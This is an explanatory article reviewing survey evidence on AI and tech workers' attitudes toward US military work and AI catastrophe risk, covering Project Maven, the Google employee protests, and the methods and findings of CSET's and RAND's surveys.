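# What AI and Tech Workers Think About Military Work and AI Risk: The Survey Evidence

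## Why AI workers were surveyed, and who was asked

Two questions recur in surveys of people who build or study artificial intelligence: whether they would work for the military, and how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe. The catastrophe question came first in this literature, with a series of surveys of AI researchers about the future of their technology that began in 2016. The military question became pressing in 2018, when Google employees protested against a contract with the US Department of Defense (DOD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

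The Pentagon wants to know what these workers think mostly because it needs to recruit them. In *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, a report for the research institute RAND, Voss and Ryseff (2022) say the Department of Defense (DOD) no longer drives investment in advanced technology. The best AI engineers now work for software companies that earn most of their money outside the department. In 2020 DOD sought approval for a RAND survey of software engineers, at an estimated cost of $650,000. It argued in *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* that a divide between these engineers and the national security community could cut the military off from the talent it needs.

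Employers have a nearer worry, which is whether their own engineers will refuse a contract after the company has signed it.

People outside the industry want to know what those closest to the technology fear. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI researchers are well placed to spot new risks. Researchers can also choose to work for organizations that share their values. The risk that draws most attention is existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control over the future. A person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is informally called p(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the figure at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero.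 A survey is needed to learn what is typical among the thousands of other people in the field.

### Project Maven

On April 26, 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work created Project Maven with a two-page memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones were producing more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted software that would detect and classify objects in the footage and send alerts, at first for the campaign against the Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said it would start with 38 classes of object, and he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he also said that AI would not select targets in combat any time soon and that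 the department could build the software only with commercial partners.

Cukor's remark about targets distinguishes Maven from a lethal autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The Pentagon described Maven as software for reading video, with a person at the end of the process. Such software could still improve the targeting of drone strikes, and someone may object to helping with that while accepting that no machine chooses the targets.

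Google won a Maven contract through a third-party contractor in September 2017, and the public learned of it from press reports in March 2018. Executives played it down as a $9 million deal, but according to The Intercept (2018), the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and, as eWeek reported, to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times wrote about it in April, and more than 4,000 by June. About a dozen employees resigned. Google called the work "non-offensive," and a spokesman said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the situation, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource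 Centre's *'The business of war'*.

On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company's AI drone contract with the Pentagon would end in March 2019 and would not be replaced, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) announced that Google would not support the use of AI for weaponized systems. She did not rule out the military as a customer, and said that work on cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare would continue.

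Google later removed its pledge against AI for weapons from its public website in February 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Staff wrote another open letter. This time the company's leadership stood by the deal, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

Neither letter could show what the rest of Google thought. The 2018 signers were a fraction of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a petition does not record disagreement. Employees who did not sign may have liked the contract, had no opinion, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan in 2026 that some colleagues did not know about that year's letter.

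*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) collected competing claims about the rift between the tech industry and DOD. Two writers in The Atlantic called it real and deep, while an officer at the Pentagon's own Silicon Valley outpost called it "really a non-story." Events at other companies could support either view. Some Microsoft employees urged their company not to bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but Microsoft bid and won it in October 2019. DOD complained in its 2020 application that most writing about the rift relied on writers' preconceptions or anecdotes about individual engineers. Ryseff's *Study Recruitment Plan* gave the wave of petitions, confrontations at internal meetings and walkouts as the reason for RAND's study. The surveys sought the views of workers who had not signed petitions.

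### Four populations that reports often merge

A headline about what "AI experts" think may refer to any of four groups. The groups overlap, since one person can publish papers, work at a leading AI company and keep a LinkedIn profile. Surveyors reach each group differently, and the method largely determines who ends up in the sample.

*AI professionals* are people with AI skills who work in industry, whether or not they publish research. To find them, Aiken and her coauthors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched LinkedIn for profiles that listed at least one of seven skills, such as machine learning or computer vision. They kept the six US metropolitan areas with the most such people. Within each area, they picked the companies with the highest concentration of AI skills in each of three size brackets, then drew employees at random. This method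 reaches product engineers whom an academic survey would miss, but it relies on what people choose to put on their profiles and leaves out smaller centers such as Austin and Chicago. RAND instead chose software engineers by university or employer, without requiring AI skills, as CSET explained in a later comparison.

*AI researchers* are people who publish papers on AI. Their names and affiliations are public, so a surveyor can compile a nearly complete list. Zhang and colleagues wrote to people whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) drew 2,778 participants from six publication venues. Most respondents from such lists work at universities. Aiken and colleagues put the share at about 80 percent in Zhang's survey. Zhang's team acknowledge that their approach may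 underweight industry researchers who focus on products. Those researchers are the most likely to be involved in a defense contract.

No comparable list exists for *alignment researchers*, who work inside and outside companies to make AI systems do what people intend. Surveyors find them through the field's own events and invitations, which leads to self-selection, because people who turn up have already decided that the subject deserves their time. The same difficulty arises with other audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from Grace's survey to people attending a public event at Harvard University, and their answers were far from those in the original survey. Self-selection probably accounts for part of the gap, but how much is unknown, because the populations also differed, the Harvard version added a qualifying word and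 offered ranges instead of a blank for a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

*Lab staff* are employees in any role, including lawyers and recruiters as well as scientists, at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders usually have no staff directory to sample from, so much of what they know about staff views comes from signatures on open letters. For example, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported hundreds of signers, citing the letter's organizers. Such a count gives a rough minimum for how many staff agree with a particular letter, but not the share who agree, because no one knows how many people read it and decided against signing.

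Even perfect sampling would not make these groups interchangeable. If researchers choose employers that fit their values, as Zhang's team suggests, the people who object most to a lab's work will tend not to work there. Self-selection probably has the opposite effect among alignment researchers, many of whom entered the field because they already took the danger seriously. Military work is also a more remote prospect for a professor imagining weapons research at a university than for an engineer at a cloud company, who may be thinking of next quarter's project.

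### How the surveys ask and count

The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer, and it depends on whether partly completed questionnaires count. Aiken's team emailed about 4,000 people and received 160 responses, a rate of 4 percent, or 3 percent excluding partly completed questionnaires. Zhang's team contacted 3,030 researchers and reported a rate of 17 percent, counting everyone who completed at least part of the survey.

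A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer hold different views from those who do not, an error called *nonresponse bias*. For example, if engineers who dislike the military delete an email about the Pentagon and engineers with defense experience open it, the results will look friendlier to DOD than the workforce is. The opposite could also happen, if angry people are the keenest to reply. The size of the error depends on both how many people don't reply and how much their views differ. Aiken's team compared their respondents with the target population by city and size of employer and found limited differences. They also tried an invitation that left out the words "defense" and "security," and the response rate barely changed. Both checks are somewhat reassuring, but as Aiken's team acknowledge, neither measures the attitudes of people who never replied.

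Most questions about military work use an *agreement scale*, or Likert scale, on which respondents choose a point between two extremes. Zhang's scale runs from −2 for "strongly oppose" to 2 for "strongly support." Researchers can report the share of people at each point or the average, but the average can mislead because a score near zero may mean that respondents are indifferent or that they are evenly split between support and opposition. Respondents may also choose "neutral" either because they have weighed both sides or because they have no opinion.

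The scales also measure different things. RAND asked how comfortable engineers were with particular military uses of AI. CSET asked how people felt about working on a DOD project themselves. Zhang asked about other researchers doing such work in the respondent's country. A person could be comfortable with the army using AI to manage its supplies, have no objection to colleagues building the system and still not want to work on it. Willingness to work on a project is a *stated intention*, what people say they would do in a situation they may never have faced, so CSET goes too far when it treats willingness as a measure of behavior in its comparison.

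In a *scenario experiment*, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of an invented case. Aiken's team described a DOD-funded AI project in six versions, varying its purpose (office administration, humanitarian relief or the battlefield) and its scope (the United States or the world). Because the groups are alike on average, the researchers can attribute a difference in willingness to the description, allowing for chance. The comparison holds for the people who took part, but it doesn't correct for any differences between them and the people who didn't.

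*Open questions* let people answer in their own words and give reasons that the designers did not foresee. When CSET asked for the best reason to take DOD money, for example, some respondents wrote about advancing scientific knowledge, which was not on its multiple-choice list. But someone has to sort the answers into categories, and vivid ones attract more attention than their number warrants. Both quotations in the title of CSET's report are answers to open questions, and the report warns that they mark two poles of opinion and do not represent its central findings.

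Surveys about catastrophe mostly rely on probability estimates. In one question, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Because wording affects such estimates, they often gave different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. For forecasts of AI progress, half the participants estimated the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year, and the other half named the year by which it would have a given chance of being reached. Comparing the two groups shows how much the wording changes the answers, but not which wording produces more accurate ones. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack experience in forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape what happens.

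## CSET's survey of US AI professionals on working with the Defense Department

Before 2020, survey evidence on tech workers and the military was thin and mixed. Aiken and colleagues found two earlier surveys. In a 2016 study by the Center for a New American Security and the Copia Institute, nearly 80 percent of a small group of technology and security-policy professionals rated collaboration between their communities poor or very poor. In a survey that BuzzFeed News published in February 2019, 59 percent of respondents, mostly tech workers, agreed that tech companies should work with the US government on military projects. BuzzFeed gave few details about how it found the respondents. CSET asked AI professionals about working on military projects themselves.

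CSET's researchers sent out the survey between March and May 2020, as many of the people on their list were moving to remote work because of the pandemic, and CSET published the report in November 2020. The survey is often dated to 2019, including in CSET's own later summary, but only the preparation took place that year. To refine the questions, the researchers held focus groups with six people in San Francisco in November 2019 and nine in Boston that December.

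### Who answered

The LinkedIn sample came from San Francisco, New York, Seattle, Boston, Washington and Los Angeles, and the researchers found email addresses through online profiles and address-finding services. They had patchy data on small companies, so they oversampled large ones. Of the respondents, 62 percent worked for a company with more than 10,000 employees. Sixty percent named engineering as one of their main activities, and about half named applied research. Among those who reported their citizenship, 81 percent were US citizens.

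Few people replied to the pilot versions in March and April, so Aiken's team shortened the questionnaire. The main version, sent in May, had five core questions and 20 optional ones. Over the whole survey, 28 percent of respondents completed only the short version, 42 percent finished the long one, and 31 percent started the long one but didn't finish.

Almost none of the findings are based on all 160 respondents. The headline question has 140 answers and the experiment has 118. Most other questions, including those on ethics, trust and familiarity with DOD, have between 60 and 80. The researchers compare the reasons given by 34 people who like DOD work with those given by 17 who dislike it.

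About 7 percent of the people contacted opted out of the survey, while 4 percent responded. The few who gave a reason for opting out said that they had received the survey by mistake, had no opinion, had no time or did not feel comfortable answering.

### The headline result and its neutral middle

CSET's main question was whether respondents generally felt positive, neutral or negative about working on an AI project with DOD funding. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that 38 percent were positive, 39 percent neutral and 24 percent negative. That is about 53, 54 and 33 people, respectively.

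These totals combine answers to two questions. The 42 pilot respondents were asked about "working on DOD contracts at a company," with no mention of AI, and chose from three answers. The 90 later respondents used a five-point scale that included extremely positive and extremely negative. Few chose either extreme, and more of those chose the positive one. CSET put the extremely negative share at 7 percent, which is about six people if it is a share of those 90.

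Commentators have tended to add the neutral answers to the positive ones. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley should fight its stigma against military work* reported that 78 percent of AI professionals saw Pentagon work as positive or neutral. One could equally report that 62 percent saw it as negative or neutral. The neutral group is larger than either of the others, so how to interpret the survey depends heavily on what neutral people would do when offered a real project.

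Some evidence suggests that many neutral respondents knew little about DOD. Respondents who were less familiar with the department tended to give neutral answers, and 59 percent of those asked about specific DOD-funded AI projects were not at all familiar with any. If so, their views could move in either direction as they learn more. Aiken told FedScoop that a "pretty significant chunk" of the industry felt strongly about not working with DOD, but that it was "not enough to merit the narrative" of a rift.

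### Reasons for and against

The researchers next asked everyone to give, in their own words and in random order, the most convincing reason to work on a DOD AI contract and the most convincing reason not to. About 65 percent of the reasons in favor were about doing good, most often for the country. One person cited "helping protect my country and its citizens," and another noted that DOD research had led to the internet and GPS. Forty percent mentioned research opportunities or money, such as access to unusual datasets and funding for "research which doesn't have an immediate commercial application."

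Asked about reasons to refuse, 59 percent wrote about causing harm. Some ruled out any part in it, including one who had the impression that much of DOD's work was "basically pointless murder." Others objected to particular things, such as autonomous weapons, mass surveillance or offensive uses. One assumed the work would serve purposes they disagreed with unless someone could show that it sat in one of the department's harmless "nooks and crannies." The next most common complaints were about research conditions: limits on publishing, bureaucracy and a lack of control over the project's direction. Seven people said there was no convincing reason to refuse. Only two mentioned the Trump administration, although it was an election year.

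The 59 percent includes people who would happily take a DOD contract, because every respondent had to name the best argument against taking one. CSET's later summary uses the figure to explain why some respondents were unwilling, but answers to this question can't show that.

Doing good was by a wide margin the top reason in favor when respondents answered in their own words, but when they then picked from fixed lists, the most popular benefit was interesting problems, followed by access to unique resources. A little under half chose civic duty or the chance to influence DOD. Aiken likewise told Axios that the biggest draw was "doing cutting-edge research on complex problems" (*AI talent appears open to working on defense*).

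Aiken and colleagues offer two explanations. Their list may have had too few options about doing good, or people may think of doing good first but find the other benefits more persuasive once they see them. The wording may also have contributed. The open question was about the most "convincing" reason, which invites people to give a good argument, while the list was about what they found "personally compelling," which is closer to asking about their motives.

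The two methods gave the same result for drawbacks. Discomfort with how DOD might use the work was the most common choice from the list, and most of those who ranked their choices put it first. Paperwork, security clearances, under-resourced projects and publishing restrictions came next. Fewer people worried about low prestige or what their peers would think. One respondent wrote "pays less" in the space for other answers.

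People with positive and negative views of DOD work had different complaints. Those with negative views overwhelmingly chose discomfort with how DOD would use the technology. Only a minority of those with positive views did, and just one of the 34 said they disagreed with DOD's mission. They complained more about clearances and poor resources, each of which bothered only one of the 17 negative respondents. Judging by these small numbers, cutting paperwork and speeding up clearances would mainly please people who already want to work with DOD.

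### What would make people more willing

The survey asked what would make respondents more willing to work with the Defense Department, and 133 people answered, one of the larger response counts in the survey. They could choose any of nine factors. The most popular was providing a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, which came first among people with positive and negative views alike. A majority also chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40 percent chose defensive rather than offensive applications, and similar shares chose stronger department commitments on safety and security or on privacy and bias.

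People with positive and negative views differed on two factors. Forty-five percent of those with negative views said that administrative or non-combat work would make them more willing, compared with 25 percent of those with positive views. A growing threat from foreign adversaries was chosen by 40 percent of the positive group and 9 percent of the negative group, or three people. The argument that America must keep up with its rivals, which is common in appeals to Silicon Valley, therefore seems to work best on people who already have positive views. These answers do not show how many reluctant people would agree to do the work, because someone can become more willing and still refuse.

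DOD had also tried to reassure people in February 2020 by adopting five ethical principles for AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the department's Joint AI Center, suggested that Project Maven might have turned out differently if the principles had existed then. Aiken's team gave respondents a link to the principles and asked whether they changed anything. More than half of the 72 who answered said no, and nearly all the others said they were more willing to work with DOD.

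Two-thirds of respondents had never heard of the principles, so most were judging a document they had just been shown, before seeing whether DOD would follow it. Because the first questionnaires went out only about a month after DOD adopted the principles, this result is weak evidence of how well DOD publicized them over time.

### Experience, familiarity and trust

Just over half of respondents said they had worked for an organization with DOD-funded projects. They viewed DOD work more positively than the rest, especially if they had worked on such a project themselves. People who knew more about DOD, particularly its AI projects, were also more positive, as were those who trusted the US government. These comparisons involve between 34 and 74 people each. Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference between the East and West Coasts or between larger and smaller employers.

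Because familiarity with the military was linked to more favorable views of it, CSET advised DOD to explain its AI work better, although Aiken told FedScoop that the link was not causal. Summarizing Aiken and colleagues' report, Abhishek Gupta of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested two ways in which experience could change minds. People might find the work more worthwhile and less warlike than they had expected, or they might get used to it, including its ethical problems.

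People with experience of military work may also have viewed it more favorably to begin with, since those who object can avoid it, so the experience itself may not have changed anyone's mind. The survey offers some support for this. Of 72 people asked whether concerns about DOD had ever affected their careers, some said yes, most often in decisions about where to work or which projects to take.

Using federal contracting records, Aiken's team found that 63 percent of respondents worked for a company that had held a DOD contract since 2015, but these respondents were no more positive than the others. Only reported experience made a difference. The researchers think that employees who don't know about their company's DOD work are unlikely to be influenced by it. This is plausible, since many employees at a company of more than 10,000 may have little to do with a defense contract.

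Only 17 percent of respondents always knew who was funding their projects, and fewer than a third knew more than half the time, but nearly all said they regularly thought about the consequences of the technology they worked on. People with negative views of DOD work rated the importance of the funding source at 4.4 on average, compared with 3.5 among people with positive views. An engineer who strongly objects to military money may therefore be working on a military project without realizing it.

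### Five contracts

The earlier questions asked about DOD work in general, leaving respondents to imagine what it involved. In the experiment, Aiken's team showed each person one specific contract and asked how willing they would be to work on it. The humanitarian and battlefield contracts each had a US and a global version, and the office contract had only one version, for a total of five descriptions.

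| Contract | What the AI would do | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| US humanitarian | Help predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States | 21 |
| Global humanitarian | Help predict extreme weather for disaster relief abroad, with US allies | 26 |
| US battlefield | Make soldiers more effective through augmented-reality headsets, for US combat efforts | 19 |
| Global battlefield | The same headsets, in an initiative with US allies for global security | 27 |
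| Back office | Improve DOD's back-office operations | 25 |

In every version, the respondent's company had relevant expertise and was considering a bid. Respondents rated their willingness, and the researchers counted both "very willing" and "somewhat willing" as willing.

Eighty-six percent were willing to work on the US humanitarian contract, 81 percent on the global humanitarian contract, and 42 percent (eight of 19 people) on the US battlefield contract. The exact figures deserve little weight because, in groups this small, one person's answer moves the result by about four or five percentage points. But when the researchers pooled the two humanitarian groups and the two battlefield groups, average willingness was 0.9 points higher for humanitarian work, a statistically significant difference. Willingness did not differ significantly between contracts for the United States alone and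 those involving allies.

This last finding seems to conflict with the popularity of "global benefit" among the factors that would raise willingness. Aiken and colleagues attribute this to their own wording, which gave humanitarian relief as an example of global benefit. Respondents were probably responding to the mention of relief rather than the word "global."

Respondents were less willing to work on the office contract than one might expect. Their average willingness was 0.6 points lower than for the humanitarian contracts, and closer to the level for battlefield work. Few people are likely to have strong moral objections to better office software, even at the Pentagon, so the work may just have sounded dull. Interesting problems were the most popular benefit on the fixed list, and respondents may not have expected many in "back-office operations."

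Boredom could have affected the results throughout the experiment because the contracts differed in technical task as well as purpose. An engineer might prefer predicting storms to building headsets because the problem is more interesting, whatever the military does with the result. A cleaner test would have kept the task the same, for example image recognition, and changed only its use. The experiment also had no version with a civilian sponsor, so it cannot show how many people turn down work because the sponsor is DOD. If the national weather service had offered the same forecasting contract, perhaps 95 percent would have accepted it, or perhaps 86 percent.

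Across all five descriptions, 64 percent of respondents were willing, and 41 percent were very willing. The researchers conclude that AI professionals are not unwilling by default. That is fair for these projects, but the average depends on how many people read each description. Forty-seven of the 118 respondents read about weather forecasting, and the average would have been lower if fewer had read about forecasting and more had read about headsets.

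### What they would do if their employer bid

After rating the contract, respondents said what they would do if their employer bid for it. Aiken's team took most of the possible actions from Zhang's survey of AI researchers, in which only people who opposed a military project received this question. The team asked everyone, and added the options of expressing interest in joining the project and speaking out in favor of the bid.

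Overall, 36 percent would express interest, 24 percent would do nothing and 20 percent would avoid working on the project. Expressing interest was the most common response to the humanitarian contracts, while avoiding the project was the most common response to the battlefield ones. Some would raise concerns with a superior, mostly about the battlefield contracts. Very few would join a public protest, speak out publicly against the bid, or resign or threaten to resign.

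The researchers also added up the supportive and opposing actions for each contract. For the battlefield and office contracts, most of the actions were against the bid. This is weaker evidence of opposition than it seems, because the list had only two ways to support a bid and many more ways to oppose it. The researchers also counted avoiding the project as opposition, which puts someone who would quietly ask for a different assignment in the same category as someone who would quit.

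The difference matters to employers. A company can usually work around engineers who would rather do something else if enough of their colleagues are willing, and many respondents in this survey were willing to do at least the humanitarian work. Avoidance is also hard to detect. Managers may have trouble staffing a military project without hearing any complaints, and journalists would miss the avoidance because they count signatures and resignations.

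### The headset problem

The experiment's main weakness is its choice of battlefield contract. The augmented-reality headset was described as a way to make soldiers more effective in combat, but it is far from a lethal autonomous weapon because it displays information to a soldier, who still decides whether to shoot. None of the five contracts involved such a weapon. Elsewhere in the survey, Aiken's team asked how familiar people were with the international debate about lethal autonomous weapons, but not what they thought of them.

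Many critics of autonomous weapons do not oppose all military AI. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a November 2020 essay in support of the Future of Life Institute's campaign, accepts that AI has appropriate roles in the military but calls for international limits on particular kinds of weapon. An engineer with these views could answer "very willing" to the headset contract but refuse ever to work on an autonomous drone. CSET's results would not distinguish this engineer from a colleague who would build either.

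The 42 percent for the US battlefield contract therefore doesn't measure how many would work on autonomous weapons. The share would probably be smaller, given how many people mentioned weapons and killing in their written answers, but the survey can't show how much smaller. It also didn't cover intermediate cases, such as software that recommends a target for a human to approve, or the kind of work that started the argument, analyzing drone footage.

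CSET addressed respondents' fears about autonomous weapons in a commentary on the survey. It quoted people who worried about building "autonomous killer drones" and treated this partly as a misconception, because other CSET research had found that DOD's investments in autonomy mainly supported systems that work alongside people. That may have been true of the budget in 2020, but engineers who hand over software have little say in how the military uses it five years later. Discomfort with how DOD would use the work was the most common objection in the survey, and better publicity about current projects would not resolve it.

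*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites the survey as the only contemporary study of how far ethics affects commercial AI firms' willingness to work with DOD, and concludes from it that ethical concerns largely fail to deter AI professionals. That is about right for disaster relief, but for combat projects it is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which fewer than half of those offered the US headset contract were willing to work on it. The survey also covered employees, and FedScoop noted that it did not separate out those who could sign contracts.

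CSET does not appear to have repeated the survey. *Survey Methods*, CSET's list of its survey research, had no newer study of the subject in August 2026. Its later surveys covered other subjects, including one that asked more than 400 AI researchers about their access to computing power, and it also announced projects on AI regulation and biotechnology. As of October 2026, its recent work on the AI workforce concerned job counts and training rather than attitudes to defense. The figures therefore date from before Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025 and agreed to classified Pentagon work in 2026, and nobody has surveyed the same population again to see whether opinions have shifted. The closest follow-up was a 2021 RAND survey, which asked a larger group of software engineers about a wider range of military uses, including, as CSET noted in comparing the two surveys, lethal force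 without human supervision.

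## RAND's survey of software engineers on specific military uses of AI

For RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), James Ryseff and colleagues described possible US military uses of AI to engineers and asked how comfortable they were with each. They collected 1,178 responses between December 2020 and April 2021, according to Edwards's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (2022). That is more than seven times as many as CSET had, but only 1.1 percent of the people RAND contacted replied, and the Pentagon paid for the survey.

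### Three groups of engineers

RAND compared staff at three large technology companies, engineers at defense contractors, and alumni of top computer science departments. Ryseff planned to recruit the first group from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. RAND calls these workers "Silicon Valley," although Microsoft and Amazon are based in the Seattle area. Ryseff picked the companies because they could build advanced AI but did not typically take Pentagon contracts. That description was already doubtful for Microsoft, which had won the JEDI cloud contract in 2019.

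The alumni came from ten departments, including those at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They were meant to represent people who had the skills to build AI but might have chosen a startup or a smaller company. The contractor group was to come from firms such as Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Palantir, which earn most of their revenue from the Defense Department. According to the department's *Supporting Statement*, part of its application to run the survey, it wanted to use these comparisons to learn whether engineers at the leading technology companies had distinctive objections, perhaps because they knew the technology well, or whether engineers elsewhere shared their views.

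The comparison can show that the groups differ, but not why. Like the CSET respondents who had done military work, contractor engineers may have been comfortable with such work before they took the job.

Ryseff had planned a much larger study, with 5,000 completed questionnaires from ten populations. These included 1,000 software engineers at any kind of company, 1,000 members of the American public, and about 100 computer science students and professors. None of these groups is among the three in the published comparison. Without the public sample, the results can't show whether engineers are more wary of military AI than other Americans.

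The planners were also too optimistic about precision. The statistical part of the application, the *Supporting Statement*, gave the margin of error for a group of 100 people as 5 percentage points. That is the standard error for a result of 50 percent, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100). The usual 95 percent margin is about twice as large, or 10 points. It would be about 3 points for the full 1,178 responses and about 5 for a single group of 400. These figures assume a random sample, but RAND planned to recruit through targeted advertisements and purchased contact lists. Small differences between the three groups in the survey are therefore weak evidence that the groups' views really differ.

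### What the scenarios varied

RAND's summary of the study, which an Argentine defense university reprinted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, lists three of the factors that changed from one scenario to the next:

- how far the AI was from the battlefield
- how destructive the action was
- how closely a human oversaw the algorithm

At one end were back-office tasks with no connection to the use of force. At the other, AI controlled lethal activity in combat.

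Respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with several uses that RAND classed as protective or away from the battlefield, according to CSET's later comparison of the two studies. These included auditing financial transactions, helping after natural disasters, optimizing battlefield supply chains and using force to intercept unmanned weapons.

The last two are the most informative, since few people would object to the army using AI to check its accounts. A battlefield supply chain delivers ammunition as well as food, and respondents accepted that use too, so being close to the fighting was not enough to put them off. They also accepted the use of force, as long as the target was a machine. Most of these engineers seem to have accepted military uses of AI that stopped short of killing people.

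This distinction is harder to maintain in engineering than in a questionnaire, because software that detects and tracks an incoming drone has much in common with software that detects and tracks a truck with people in it.

Respondents were less comfortable with scenarios that involved killing. They had significant concerns about AI that recommends lethal force but leaves the decision to a human, and 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision. CSET's comparison overstates the latter result by describing respondents as "uniformly" uncomfortable. The other 29 percent did not say they were uncomfortable, though some of them may have been neutral.

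These two scenarios come closest to isolating the effect of human oversight, because both involve AI in killing and differ mainly in who decides. Most other pairs differ in several ways at once. Disaster relief, for example, is less destructive than a lethal strike and also further from combat, so a difference in how comfortable engineers are with the two can't be attributed to either factor alone.

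RAND's best-known figure on lethal uses is much lower than 71 percent. In its key findings, about one-third of respondents from the three technology companies were uncomfortable with "lethal use cases for AI." The two numbers almost certainly measure different things. If the three groups were equal in size and only a third of the technology workers objected to unsupervised killing, about 90 percent of the alumni and contractor engineers would have to object for the total to reach 71 percent. Engineers at weapons makers are unlikely to have objected so much more often than engineers at the technology companies. More likely, the one-third figure refers to lethal uses in which a human stays in charge, or averages over several kinds of lethal use. Quoting it as the share of tech workers who oppose autonomous weapons would therefore greatly understate their opposition.

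### Threats, force and trust

The questionnaire also asked about respondents' views of the world, to test whether unease about military AI was part of a broader dislike of the military or of American power. For most respondents it was not. More than 75 percent in each of the three groups saw China and Russia as serious threats to the United States. Cyberattacks worried them most, and Edwards reported that over 66 percent in each group called them a critical threat. Nearly 90 percent of respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression. RAND finished collecting these answers ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion can't explain them.

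Still, defending an ally under attack is the easiest use of military force to justify. The Google employees who protested in 2018 were objecting to software for a drone campaign against the Islamic State, and many of them could have supported the defense of Poland without contradicting themselves. The 90 percent figure rules out widespread pacifism among the respondents, but it provides little evidence of how they would judge the wars the United States had actually been fighting.

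Respondents had little trust in leaders, including their own. They trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as elected officials and the heads of federal agencies. This matters for the scenarios because a chief executive's promise that the Pentagon will keep a person in charge is less reassuring to staff who doubt both institutions. DOD acknowledged in its application that the survey could not capture the reasoning behind such opinions, and it planned focus groups with 40 students and 30 engineers to explore it.

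Almost 20 percent of the contractor engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents. RAND presents this gap as a lack of personal connection to the military, and recommends more contact between military personnel and engineers who are not managers. Contact might help, but these figures don't show that it would make Silicon Valley engineers more comfortable with lethal AI. Much of the gap probably reflects hiring, since contractors have good reason to recruit veterans, who know the customer and often already have a security clearance.

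### Comfort is not willingness

RAND measured how comfortable software engineers were with military uses of AI, which is a judgment about what the military should do. Whether they would do the work themselves depends on pay, interest, colleagues and other job options as well as ethics. CSET likewise notes in its comparison that comfort is probably one factor in which projects people accept, but not the only one.

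Engineers' comfort with a military use of AI can differ from their willingness to build it. RAND's respondents were very comfortable with auditing, while CSET's were lukewarm about a back-office contract. This is only a hint that people can approve of a use without wanting to build it, because the samples and descriptions differed. An engineer who is uneasy about AI that recommends targets may also take a job building it, because she needs the salary or thinks the system will be safer if careful people build it.

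RAND's researchers distinguished between engineers' comfort with military uses of AI and their willingness to work on them. Their focus group guide included a question about which military uses participants found worrying and a separate one about what would affect whether an engineer wanted to work on AI for the Defense Department. But according to RAND's catalog description, the published report presents results on engineers' "willingness to contribute" to such projects, which the comfort ratings don't measure. CSET similarly concludes that both surveys found most tech professionals "comfortable and willing to work on DOD projects." RAND's ratings support "comfortable" for the milder uses, but the evidence for "willing" has to come from CSET's own, much smaller sample.

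A question about willingness can be as specific as RAND's scenarios. The questionnaire for *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students looking for jobs in Canada and the United States, asks whether they worry about their labor being used for military purposes and ties each level of concern to a decision about where to apply. Slightly concerned students would avoid only teams that directly serve military contracts, more concerned students would also avoid teams that might contribute indirectly, and strongly concerned students would avoid any company that supplies the military. The answers are still stated intentions, but an employer could use them to estimate how many applicants it would lose by taking a military contract, which it couldn't do with comfort ratings.

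### Is there an unbridgeable divide?

RAND concluded that an unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and DOD "does not appear to exist." Ryseff went a little further on Twitter, where he said that tech experts don't "oppose their companies being involved in 'the business of war.'" That phrase comes from the 2018 letter by Google employees, so he was in effect answering them. RAND repeated his remark in an issue of its newsletter, *It's Time to Tackle Truth Decay* (2022).

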